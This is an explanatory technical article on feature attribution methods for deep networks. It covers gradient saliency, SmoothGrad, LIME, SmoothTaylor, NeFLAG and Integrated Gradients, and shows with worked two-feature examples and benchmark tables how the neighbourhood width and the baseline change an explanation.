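# Feature attribution in deep networks: how the neighbourhood, the baseline and adversarial points shape an explanation

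## What a feature attribution is and which choices it rests on

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each feature of an input, that describes how much each feature contributed to one output of a model. In a photograph, the features are usually the pixels, and software shows the scores as a heatmap over the image. In a loan application, the features would be entries such as income or age. Most of the research concerns deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. A reader can't tell from a network's millions of weights why it labelled a photograph "cow". An attribution might show that the pixels of the grass contributed more to that label than those of the animal. Each attribution applies to only one prediction.

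A classifier takes an input x = (x1, …, xd), computes a score f_c(x) for every class c and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution for class c is a vector a = (a1, …, ad), in which ai is the contribution of feature xi to f_c(x). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define these contributions relative to a second input, the baseline x′. They reason that people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it, so an attribution needs a baseline to represent the cause's absence. For an object classifier, they suggest a black image.

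Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are d unknown scores but only one number to explain, so infinitely many score vectors fit the same prediction. Each method uses its own assumptions to choose among them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method relies on such assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

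The score f_c(x) is normally the logit, the raw number that the last layer produces for class c. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)),

where the sum runs over all classes k. The two quantities can part ways. With logits of 3 and 1 for two classes, the first class has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit drops to 0, that probability rises to 0.95, although the first logit has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the logit for this reason when they generated images that a network would score highly for a given class: an optimiser can raise a probability just by suppressing the other classes. Usage varies, though. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for an output between 0 and 1, and an attribution of the probability is partly an attribution of the rival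 classes' scores.

### The gradient and its blind spot

Simonyan and colleagues also introduced the simplest attribution for deep image classifiers, the gradient saliency map. In a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, the weights w show how strongly each feature affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of f_c at x0. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, computes all of these in one backward pass. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has colour channels. High values mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most.

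These maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network on 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 classes, without marking where the objects were, and then used its saliency maps to draw boxes around objects. The error on the test set was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner of that year's localisation challenge, which was trained with object locations. The result is respectable for finding objects, but it is weak evidence about which pixels the model uses, since a classifier may rely on the background. Because the maps use absolute values, they also don't show whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

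A more basic failure appears even in a function of one variable, such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is the most common non-linear function in deep networks. This f increases with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the saliency map gives x a score of 0, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues; Shrikumar and colleagues had described the problem a year earlier, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). It is usually called saturation. The function is flat at the input, so the gradient there does not reflect the earlier increase. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, does not help, because 2 × 0 is also 0.

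ReLU networks consist entirely of flat and sloping pieces of this kind. Each unit is on when its incoming sum is positive and off otherwise. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a full list of these states, one per unit, an activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. Within a region, each unit either always passes its sum through unchanged or always outputs 0, so the network is a single linear function with a constant gradient. The regions are convex. Two neighbouring regions can have the same linear function, for instance where an entire layer is off, so a network may have fewer distinct linear pieces than activation regions.

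The function above has two regions, which meet at x = 1, but even small networks have far more. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count began at roughly half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. For a network of 60 units, that is about 1,800 regions in a single plane, and a gradient computed at one input holds only in the region containing that input.

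### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score and the predicted class switches. A ReLU network's scores are linear inside each activation region, so its decision boundary is made of flat pieces. A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, and its gradient is perpendicular to that boundary, so the gradient gives exactly the direction that would flip the decision.

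Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain why this fails in deep networks. The gradient at x is perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if the linear function at x applied everywhere. Often the region where that function applies ends before reaching this boundary, so the network has no such boundary. As evidence that this is common, they point to attacks on classifiers, where taking many small gradient steps and recomputing the gradient each time typically works better than taking one large step.

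Adversarial attacks follow a model's gradients to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the predicted class changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x, measured as Euclidean distance, that makes the classifier put x + r into a different, chosen class while every pixel keeps a valid value. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it numerically and found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network in the study. People could hardly tell the altered images from the originals.

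The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Random sampling around an input therefore finds quite different points from an adversarial attack, even when both stay close to the input.

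*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of their linear nature, whereas earlier guesses blamed non-linearity and overfitting. Research on this vulnerability continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The closest adversarial example lies just across the nearest piece of the decision boundary, so attribution methods can use an attack to locate that boundary.

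### What a good attribution should satisfy

Nobody has a list of correct scores to check an attribution against. Sundararajan and colleagues turned instead to axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if a feature alone differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
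- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, f(x) − f(x′).

The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance but not sensitivity, as the saturated function shows. Completeness nearly implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature has to account for the whole difference in output. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed around these axioms, adds up gradients between the baseline and the input and satisfies all three.

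The axioms still allow uninformative attributions. For example, a rule that divides f(x) − f(x′) equally among all features that differ from the baseline satisfies all of them, yet it would give a pixel in the corner of the sky the same score as one on the cow's head. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that axioms alone may not produce a meaningful explanation.

Users want faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worry that a judge might receive a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation. They found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the literature and argue for treating it as a matter of degree, because an explanation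 approximates the model and so loses information. They also say that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because someone who could tell by looking whether a heatmap is faithful would already understand the model and not need the heatmap.

For images, the most common tests that meet this demand are the deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of their attribution, highest first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The score is the area under that curve. If the ranking is good the probability collapses early, so a low score is better. Insertion starts from an image with everything removed and restores the pixels in the same order, and there a high score is better. With x^(i) for the image in which only the top i of d pixels are back in place, the insertion score is

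(1/d) · Σ P_c(x^(i)), with the sum over i = 1, …, d.

A removed pixel still needs some value. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the detail missing from a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they used a blurred copy of the image, because pixels added to a plain canvas can form misleading shapes. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch a balloon. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still follows this convention as the standard, although *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the replacement.

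### Two rankings of the same two features

A model with two features is enough to bring most of this together:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2.

The classifier predicts the positive class when f exceeds 1, and the input to explain is (2, 1). The first term is the saturated function again, since min(x1, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1). The line x1 = 1 separates two activation regions. The gradient is (1, 0.5) to the left of this line and (0, 0.5) to the right, where the input lies. The decision boundary follows x1 + 0.5·x2 = 1 on the left and x2 = 0 on the right, and the two pieces meet at (1, 0).

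At (2, 1) the score is 1.5. According to the gradient, only x2 matters. Occlusion, which sets each feature to 0 in turn, ranks x1 above x2. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score by 1, to 0.5, and flips the prediction. Setting x2 to 0 lowers it by only 0.5, to 1, which is exactly on the decision boundary.

Both rankings are true of the model, at different scales. Shifting x1 by a tenth doesn't change the score, but removing x1 takes away two thirds of it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the first kind of attribution local and the second global, and show that they can disagree even in a linear model. Their example predicts capital after ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars. An extra dollar earns far more in the second investment, but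 the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

In the investment model, multiplying the gradient by the input converts one answer into the other. In the two-feature model, the same step gives (2 × 0, 1 × 0.5) = (0, 0.5), so x1 still gets an attribution of zero. No calculation that uses only the gradient at (2, 1) can recover x1's contribution. A method has to evaluate the model at some point where x1 is below 1, which is more than one unit away from the input.

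How far from the input x to look is therefore a choice that the model does not determine. An explanation's neighbourhood is the set of inputs around x over which it summarises the model's behaviour. A neighbourhood that extends half a unit around (2, 1) gives x1 a score of zero, but one that reaches down to x1 = 0 gives it a nonzero score. An attribution also depends on its baseline, the input from which contributions are measured. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 0.5. Relative to (1, 0), x2 still contributes 0.5, but x1 contributes 0 because raising it from 1 to 2 does not change the output.

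The remaining choice is which points a method passes through between the baseline and the input. These points don't affect the attribution in the two-feature model, where each feature contributes independently of the other, but they do in the product x1·x2, an example from Sarpong and Commey. If a method adds up gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the features share the credit equally. If it raises x1 first and then x2, x2 gets all the credit, because x1 has no effect while x2 is 0. A method can fix the points by a rule, such as following the straight line, draw them at random, or search for them by attacking the model.

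One decision can settle several of these choices. If a method uses the nearest adversarial example as its baseline, the attack determines the baseline, and the distance from the original input to that baseline limits the neighbourhood the explanation covers.

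## How large a neighbourhood the explanation covers

A gradient describes a network only inside one activation region, and in image classifiers such a region can be very small. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added imperceptible noise to a photograph and tracked the gradient at one pixel along the straight line between the original and the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the partial derivatives changed sharply. A gradient that varies this much between images that look identical means little at any one of them, so they proposed averaging it over nearby inputs.

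Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

SG_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f_c(x + ε_k)/∂x_i, with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise is Gaussian and shifts every feature independently, with a standard deviation of σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. At σ = 0 SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient, and as σ grows the mean includes gradients from more activation regions. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean is also the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose score at x is the average of f_c over all noisy copies of x. This no longer holds in some versions of the software, which take absolute values before averaging.

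In the two-feature model, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, the slope in x1 is 1 below x1 = 1 and 0 above it. At the input (2, 1) the mean gradient for x1 is therefore the probability that the noise pushes x1 from 2 to below 1:

| σ | Mean gradient for x1 | Mean gradient for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.5 |

Smoothing picks up the slope that saturation hides, but only gradually. However wide the noise, it never ranks x1 above x2, because the noise raises x1 as often as it lowers it, so the mean slope for x1 can't exceed 0.5. Multiplying the mean slopes by the input ranks x1 above x2 once σ is above about 1.48. At that width, roughly 9% of the samples have a negative x1, which would be impossible if x1 were an income or a brightness.

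Images have the same problem. A black pixel already has the lowest valid value, so half of its noisy versions fall outside the valid range at any σ. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and introduces a method of the same name that adapts the added noise to the valid range.

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond n = 50. They chose these values by looking at maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, and found that the best σ differed from image to image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which applies the technique to training images, uses similar values of 5% to 20% and about 50 samples, again chosen partly by inspecting maps. Smoothing can make a map cleaner but less faithful, because,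 as Smilkov and colleagues conceded, the scattered pixels it removes from a raw gradient map might really be central to the network's decision.

### LIME: fitting a linear model to altered copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients, so it also works on models that don't have useful ones, such as random forests. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to fit a simple, readable model to a complex one near a single input. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard software does with an image:

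1. It cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. Their test images had about 60 each.
2. It makes 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of being switched off, meaning that the software paints it over with its own mean colour or with a fixed colour such as black.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. Each copy receives a weight according to how close it is to the original.
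5. A weighted linear regression predicts the scores from the list of superpixels that are on. The coefficient of a superpixel is its attribution, and the software usually highlights the five highest.

With z_ij = 1 if superpixel j is on in copy i and 0 otherwise, step 5 chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_i π_i · (f(x_i) − β_0 − Σ_j β_j·z_ij)², with π_i = exp(−D_i² / (2ν²)),

apart from a small penalty on large coefficients. D_i is the cosine distance between the on/off list of copy i and a list with everything on, and ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. At this width a copy with a tenth of its superpixels off has a weight of 0.98, one with half of them off 0.50, and one with nine tenths off 0.02.

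The sampling makes the neighbourhood much less local than these weights suggest. With 60 superpixels, each equally likely to be on or off, about 97% of copies have between 22 and 38 superpixels off. Hardly any of the 1,000 copies resemble the original, and the kernel can only reweight the copies that were sampled. The regression therefore mostly describes how the classifier treats photographs with about half of their patches painted over, which are unlike its training data.

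Garreau and Mardaoui analysed LIME on a simple shape detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape spreads over p superpixels, switching off any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. Yet LIME gives each a coefficient of only about 1/2^(p−1), or 1/16 for five superpixels, because most of the perturbed copies of the image are already missing another part of the shape.

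The colour that replaces a switched-off superpixel matters at least as much as the width. For a linear model with a weight λ_u on pixel u, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficient for superpixel j approaches

β_j = Σ λ_u · (x_u − x̄_u), with the sum over the pixels u in the superpixel,

where x̄ is the replacement image. The kernel width has dropped out of the formula, while the replacement acts as a baseline. In the two-feature model, replacing switched-off features with 0 gives LIME coefficients of 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2 at every kernel width, since the on/off version of that model is linear. LIME gets past the saturation here because its samples jump all the way to x1 = 0. If the replacement for x1 were 1.5, the coefficient would be 0.

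By default, LIME switches off a superpixel by replacing it with its mean colour, which changes almost nothing if the superpixel already has an even colour. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested eight fixed replacement rules, including black and several kinds of average, on a photograph of a plaster (band-aid). None of them made the plaster the most important superpixel, but a version of LIME that fills the gaps with photorealistic content did. This is only one picture, chosen because default LIME fails on it, but the formula predicts this failure.

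If the replacement image is in effect a baseline, LIME should give results similar to those of methods with an explicit baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five superpixels with those from Integrated Gradients, using the replacement image as the baseline and summing the attributions over each superpixel. The overlap, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for Inception v3, where random choice would give about 0.05.

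### The same estimate from gradients and from samples

LIME and SmoothGrad look like different kinds of method, but their main difference lies in where they take samples. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a LIME variant that adds Gaussian noise to the features, without on/off switches or distance weights. They proved that with enough samples this variant and SmoothGrad both give feature i the score

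cov(f(a), a_i) / σ²,

where a is the noisy input. So a linear model fitted to Gaussian samples of the two-feature model at σ = 1 has a slope of 0.159 for x1, exactly as in the table above. Standard LIME's coefficient of 1 for the same feature comes from its choice of samples.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined whether nearby inputs get similar explanations. They showed that the score vector changes by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between two inputs, where G is the largest gradient the model can have. Doubling σ halves this bound, so a wider neighbourhood gives a stronger guarantee of stability. In their experiments on bankruptcy data, however, smaller values of σ gave stable explanations with fewer samples. The guarantee applies when the number of samples is very large. The test network was also small and smooth, with ten units per layer, so its gradients probably fluctuated much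 less than those of an image classifier.

For standard LIME, by contrast, the evidence favours wide kernels. *OptiLIME* (2020) ran LIME repeatedly on a toy dataset with one variable. As the kernel widened, the linear model fitted the black box less well, but repeated runs agreed more closely. *GLIME* (2023) likewise found LIME unstable at small widths and steadier without the distance weights. At ν = 0.1, an image copy with 22 of 60 superpixels off counts about nine times as much as one with 30 off, so the few samples that happen to have fewer superpixels off dominate the regression. Narrow Gaussian noise avoids this because every sample falls at the scale of interest and counts equally.

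### How much the kernel width changes LIME's answer

Most measurements of the kernel width use tabular data. For such data, LIME's default width is ¾·√d for d features, which exceeds 1 for two or more features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that such a neighbourhood isn't really local. Yet users have little guidance for choosing a different width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, then computed LIME coefficients for the rest at two slightly different widths. For some applicants, the coefficients differed a great deal.

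A simulation can show which neighbourhood width is right, because the researcher knows the structure of the data. In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), smaller widths more clearly recovered a dependence between features that had been built into the data. According to the same paper, no widely accepted rule exists for real data, where the structure is unknown. *Green LIME* (2025) relies on the search procedure from *OptiLIME*, which is slow because it reruns LIME for every candidate width. A search can find a compromise between fit and stability, but a no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method can be the most accurate over every neighbourhood.

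The kernel's width matters most near a decision boundary, where users also have the most reason to question a prediction. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with a function of two variables in which class 1 occupies a strip between two areas of class 0. Well inside class 0, kernels of width 1 and 2 gave stable attributions. Close to the edge of the strip, the two kernels gave markedly different attributions, because the narrower one mostly covered the steep part of the function and the wider one reached beyond it.

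Choosing the width well doesn't remove all the error, because a linear model may be too simple even for a small region. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists this as a separate cause of unfaithful explanations. HF-LIME, the alternative proposed in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, had an average error 64.8% lower than LIME's and did better at every kernel width tested.

An explanation can fit its neighbourhood well on average and still mislead. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that fidelity averages the error over the whole neighbourhood, while a user reads the explanation as a claim about only the inputs that share the highlighted features. LIME fitted the neighbourhood better than the paper's own method but could be unreliable on those inputs. Allowing LIME to use more features did not fix this and sometimes made it worse.

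### SmoothTaylor: between a cloud of points and a path

SmoothGrad averages slopes, while path methods such as Integrated Gradients also multiply each slope by the distance covered. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, combine the two. They start from a first-order Taylor expansion around some other point z:

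f(x) ≈ f(z) + Σ_i (x_i − z_i) · ∂f(z)/∂x_i.

Each term of the sum is the contribution of feature i relative to z. Since it isn't clear which z to use, SmoothTaylor draws many, usually by adding Gaussian noise to x, and averages each feature's term over them. Like Integrated Gradients, it multiplies gradients at other inputs by a difference from x, but the points form a random cloud instead of a line from a single baseline. With Gaussian points, SmoothTaylor is a special case of SmoothGrad in which each gradient is multiplied by the noise before averaging.

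With Gaussian noise, that multiplication makes the expected score respond to bends in the function and ignore constant slopes. In the two-feature model, x2 has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, and the noise moves it up as often as down, so its contributions cancel and its expected score is 0 at every σ. The expected score of x1 is 0.242 at σ = 1 and 0.704 at σ = 2, because only downward moves that take x1 below 1 count. SmoothTaylor thus reverses SmoothGrad's ranking, but it gives no credit to x2, which plainly contributes. Real maps don't show exact zeros, because a finite sample never cancels perfectly.

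Goh and colleagues nonetheless provide one of the clearest measurements of what σ does. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two pretrained classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. Following each attribution map, they replaced the highest-ranked 15 × 15 patches with random pixels, one after another, and recorded the area under the curve of the class score. As with the deletion score, lower is better. With 100 noisy points per image, the areas were:

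| σ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 0.7 | 21.39 | 21.37 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

SmoothTaylor does worse when σ is too small or too large. Goh and colleagues explain the upper rows by the activation regions. If σ is very small, most noisy points stay in the region that contains x and have the same gradient, so averaging them changes nothing. If σ is very large, the points lie so far from x that the Taylor expansion is no longer very informative about x. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scored 23.63 and 22.87, so a badly chosen σ loses most or all of SmoothTaylor's advantage. These values of σ apply to normalised pixel values. If the classifiers used the usual ImageNet normalisation, the best values, 0.3 to 0.5, correspond to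 about 7% to 11% of the pixel range, near the lower end of what Smilkov and colleagues chose by eye.

The best σ again varied between images. When Goh and colleagues searched for it separately for each image, the areas fell to 19.55 and 19.30. Part of this gain comes from choosing σ to minimise the same area that they reported.

### NeFLAG: the points where the score would fall

*Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Negative Flux Aggregation (NeFLAG), which needs neither a baseline nor a path. Random noise treats all directions alike, whereas NeFLAG and the later Local Attribution method use gradients to choose their points.

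Picture a sphere of radius ε around the input x. At each point on its surface, n̂ is the unit vector pointing straight outwards and F is the gradient of the class score. The flux at that point is the dot product F·n̂. Where it is negative, the gradient points back into the sphere, so moving further out would lower the score. Li and colleagues reason that someone who asks why the network predicted a class wants to know what would weaken the prediction, so they keep only these points and define the attribution as

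w = ∫ F ⊙ n̂ dS, over the part of the sphere with negative flux,

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature. Their justification is the divergence theorem, which equates the total flux through a closed surface with the sum of the field's divergence inside it. The theorem spares them from computing second derivatives throughout the sphere. But it applies to the total flux, so it no longer connects w to the inside of the sphere once they have dropped the positive part.

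Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for an image with thousands of pixels. The algorithm approximates it as follows:

1. Pick a random point x̃ on the sphere and compute the gradient F there.
2. Move to x̃ = x − ε·sign(F), which changes every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The algorithm allows up to 20 such steps, but on average needed fewer than two.
3. Compute the gradient at the new point and add F(x̃) ⊙ (x − x̃) to the attribution. Because x − x̃ points inwards, negative flux counts as a positive contribution.
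4. Repeat this for n points, with n = 1, 10 or 20 in the experiments.

NeFLAG uses the sign function to spread the points out, since they otherwise gather where the flux is lowest. The function also moves them off the sphere. If all d features move by ε, the new point is ε·√d away from x, which is 388 times the nominal radius ε for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. SmoothGrad's samples lie at about the same distance when σ = ε, so the two methods differ mainly in direction. NeFLAG's step is the kind that attackers use to create adversarial examples.

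On a linear function with weights a_i, the algorithm scores each feature ε·|a_i|, which is a rescaled gradient saliency map without the signs of the weights. With a small radius, NeFLAG therefore misses saturation, as the gradient does. In the two-feature model with ε = 0.5, it scores x1 at 0 and x2 at 0.25. With ε = 1.5, the scores depend on the starting point. They are (1.5, 0.75) for the roughly 27% of starting points with x1 < 1 and (0, 0.75) for the rest.

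Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, and averaged the insertion and deletion scores over black and blurred replacements. Two of the rival methods were Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, and Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which adds up gradients along attacks. For Inception v3 the results were:

| Method | Radius | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
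|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.079 | 0.465 |
| Expected Gradients | – | 0.049 | 0.478 |
| AGI | – | 0.059 | 0.480 |
| NeFLAG, 1 point | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.555 |
| NeFLAG, 1 point | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.544 |
| NeFLAG, 1 point | 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.576 |
| NeFLAG, 20 points | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.614 |
| NeFLAG, 20 points | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.625 |
| NeFLAG, 20 points | 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.624 |

NeFLAG has a large lead on insertion that holds at every radius, but its lead on deletion depends on the radius and the number of points. With a single point, it has the best deletion score only at a radius of 0.1, although Li and colleagues report that one point already beats all rivals. At 0.05 and 0.2, Expected Gradients had the better deletion score on all three classifiers. Using 20 points raises insertion further but makes deletion worse at a radius of 0.1, where NeFLAG falls behind Expected Gradients and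 AGI on every classifier.

Li and colleagues prefer to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, and NeFLAG scores highest on that measure throughout. With 20 points, changing the radius from 0.05 to 0.2 moves the difference by less than 0.03, whereas going from 1 point to 20 at a radius of 0.1 raises it by 0.06 to 0.09. The radii span only a factor of 4, though, while Goh and colleagues varied σ by a factor of 20,000. Li and colleagues also ran SmoothGrad only at its default settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much a well-chosen σ would reduce NeFLAG's advantage.

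## What the baseline does in Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad and NeFLAG sample points around the input, so their users choose a width but no baseline. With Integrated Gradients the user supplies a baseline x′, and the method adds up gradients along the straight line from x′ to the input x, however long that line is. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

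At α = 0 the point on the line is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the input. The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in that feature from the baseline to the input.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at each point of the line. Its derivative is

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i.

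Integrating the left-hand side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side gives the sum of all the attributions, which therefore equals f(x) − f(x′). The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the border between two activation regions, but the line normally crosses such borders at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. The equality is a case of the gradient theorem for line integrals, which also covers curved paths. The sum of the attributions depends only on the two end points, but how it is divided among the features depends on the path.

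### The sum used in practice

Software replaces the integral with the average gradient at m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, with k = 1, …, m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear. By completeness, the attributions should add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′). If they don't, the sum needs more steps.

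In the two-feature model, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) crosses x1 = 1 halfway. With m = 20, nine of the points lie below x1 = 1 and the tenth falls on the kink, where software usually sets the slope to 0. The score for x1 is therefore 2 × 9/20 = 0.9 instead of 1, and the total is 1.4 instead of 1.5. With m = 300, the total is 1.493. Passing the completeness check doesn't prove that each score is accurate, since errors in different features can cancel. The check also can't detect a poor baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

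Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, used 500 steps for Inception V4, an image classifier. They plotted the score along the line and found that it rose early and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from points near the baseline. If the baseline is black, those points are very dark copies of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey warn that this early stretch tends to lie outside the data distribution, where training has not constrained the gradients. Most of the attribution may therefore come from points where the network's behaviour is least relevant to its normal use.

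### One input, four baselines

Four baselines give four different attributions for the input (2, 1), whose score is 1.5:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of x1 and x2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | Why is the score higher than with both features at 0? |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.5) | With x1 at 2, what did raising x2 from 0 to 1 add? |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | With x2 at 1, what did raising x1 from 0 to 2 add? |
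| (3, 3) | 2.5 | (0, −1) | Why is the score lower than with both features at 3? |

The attributions in each row satisfy completeness. For the baseline (3, 3), for example, they add up to 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. The model and the input are the same in all four rows, yet x1 ranks first in two rows and gets zero attribution in the other two.

Those two zeros have different causes, although a heatmap would show them in the same colour. Between (3, 3) and the input, x1 falls from 3 to 2, but this doesn't affect the score because the function is flat there. Between (2, 0) and the input, x1 doesn't change, so its zero carries no information about the model.

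Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself instead of a difference between two scores. They add that the baseline should contain no signal, because an adversarial example can also score near zero. Their black image meets both conditions. For text, they suggest replacing each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with a vector of zeros.

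### Features that equal their baseline value

When a feature equals its baseline value, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero whatever the slope. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the map for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. When they used a different constant colour as the baseline, the map left out pixels of that colour instead, even those in the main object.

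The effect is gradual. If black is 0 and white is 1, a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 gets the same score as a white pixel only if its average slope is ten times as large. Sarpong and Commey object that a zero baseline therefore confuses how much a feature matters to the model with how far its value is from zero.

Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical network that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of 0, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would attribute none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar, although such a level would be fatal.

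Ancona and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the networks, which cannot accept an input with a feature missing. A baseline therefore has to represent absence with a valid input value, which a real feature may also have. Sturmfels and colleagues concede that a baseline should cause some blindness, since an explanation should not assign importance to absent features. But with a black baseline, the formula cannot distinguish a missing pixel from a black one.

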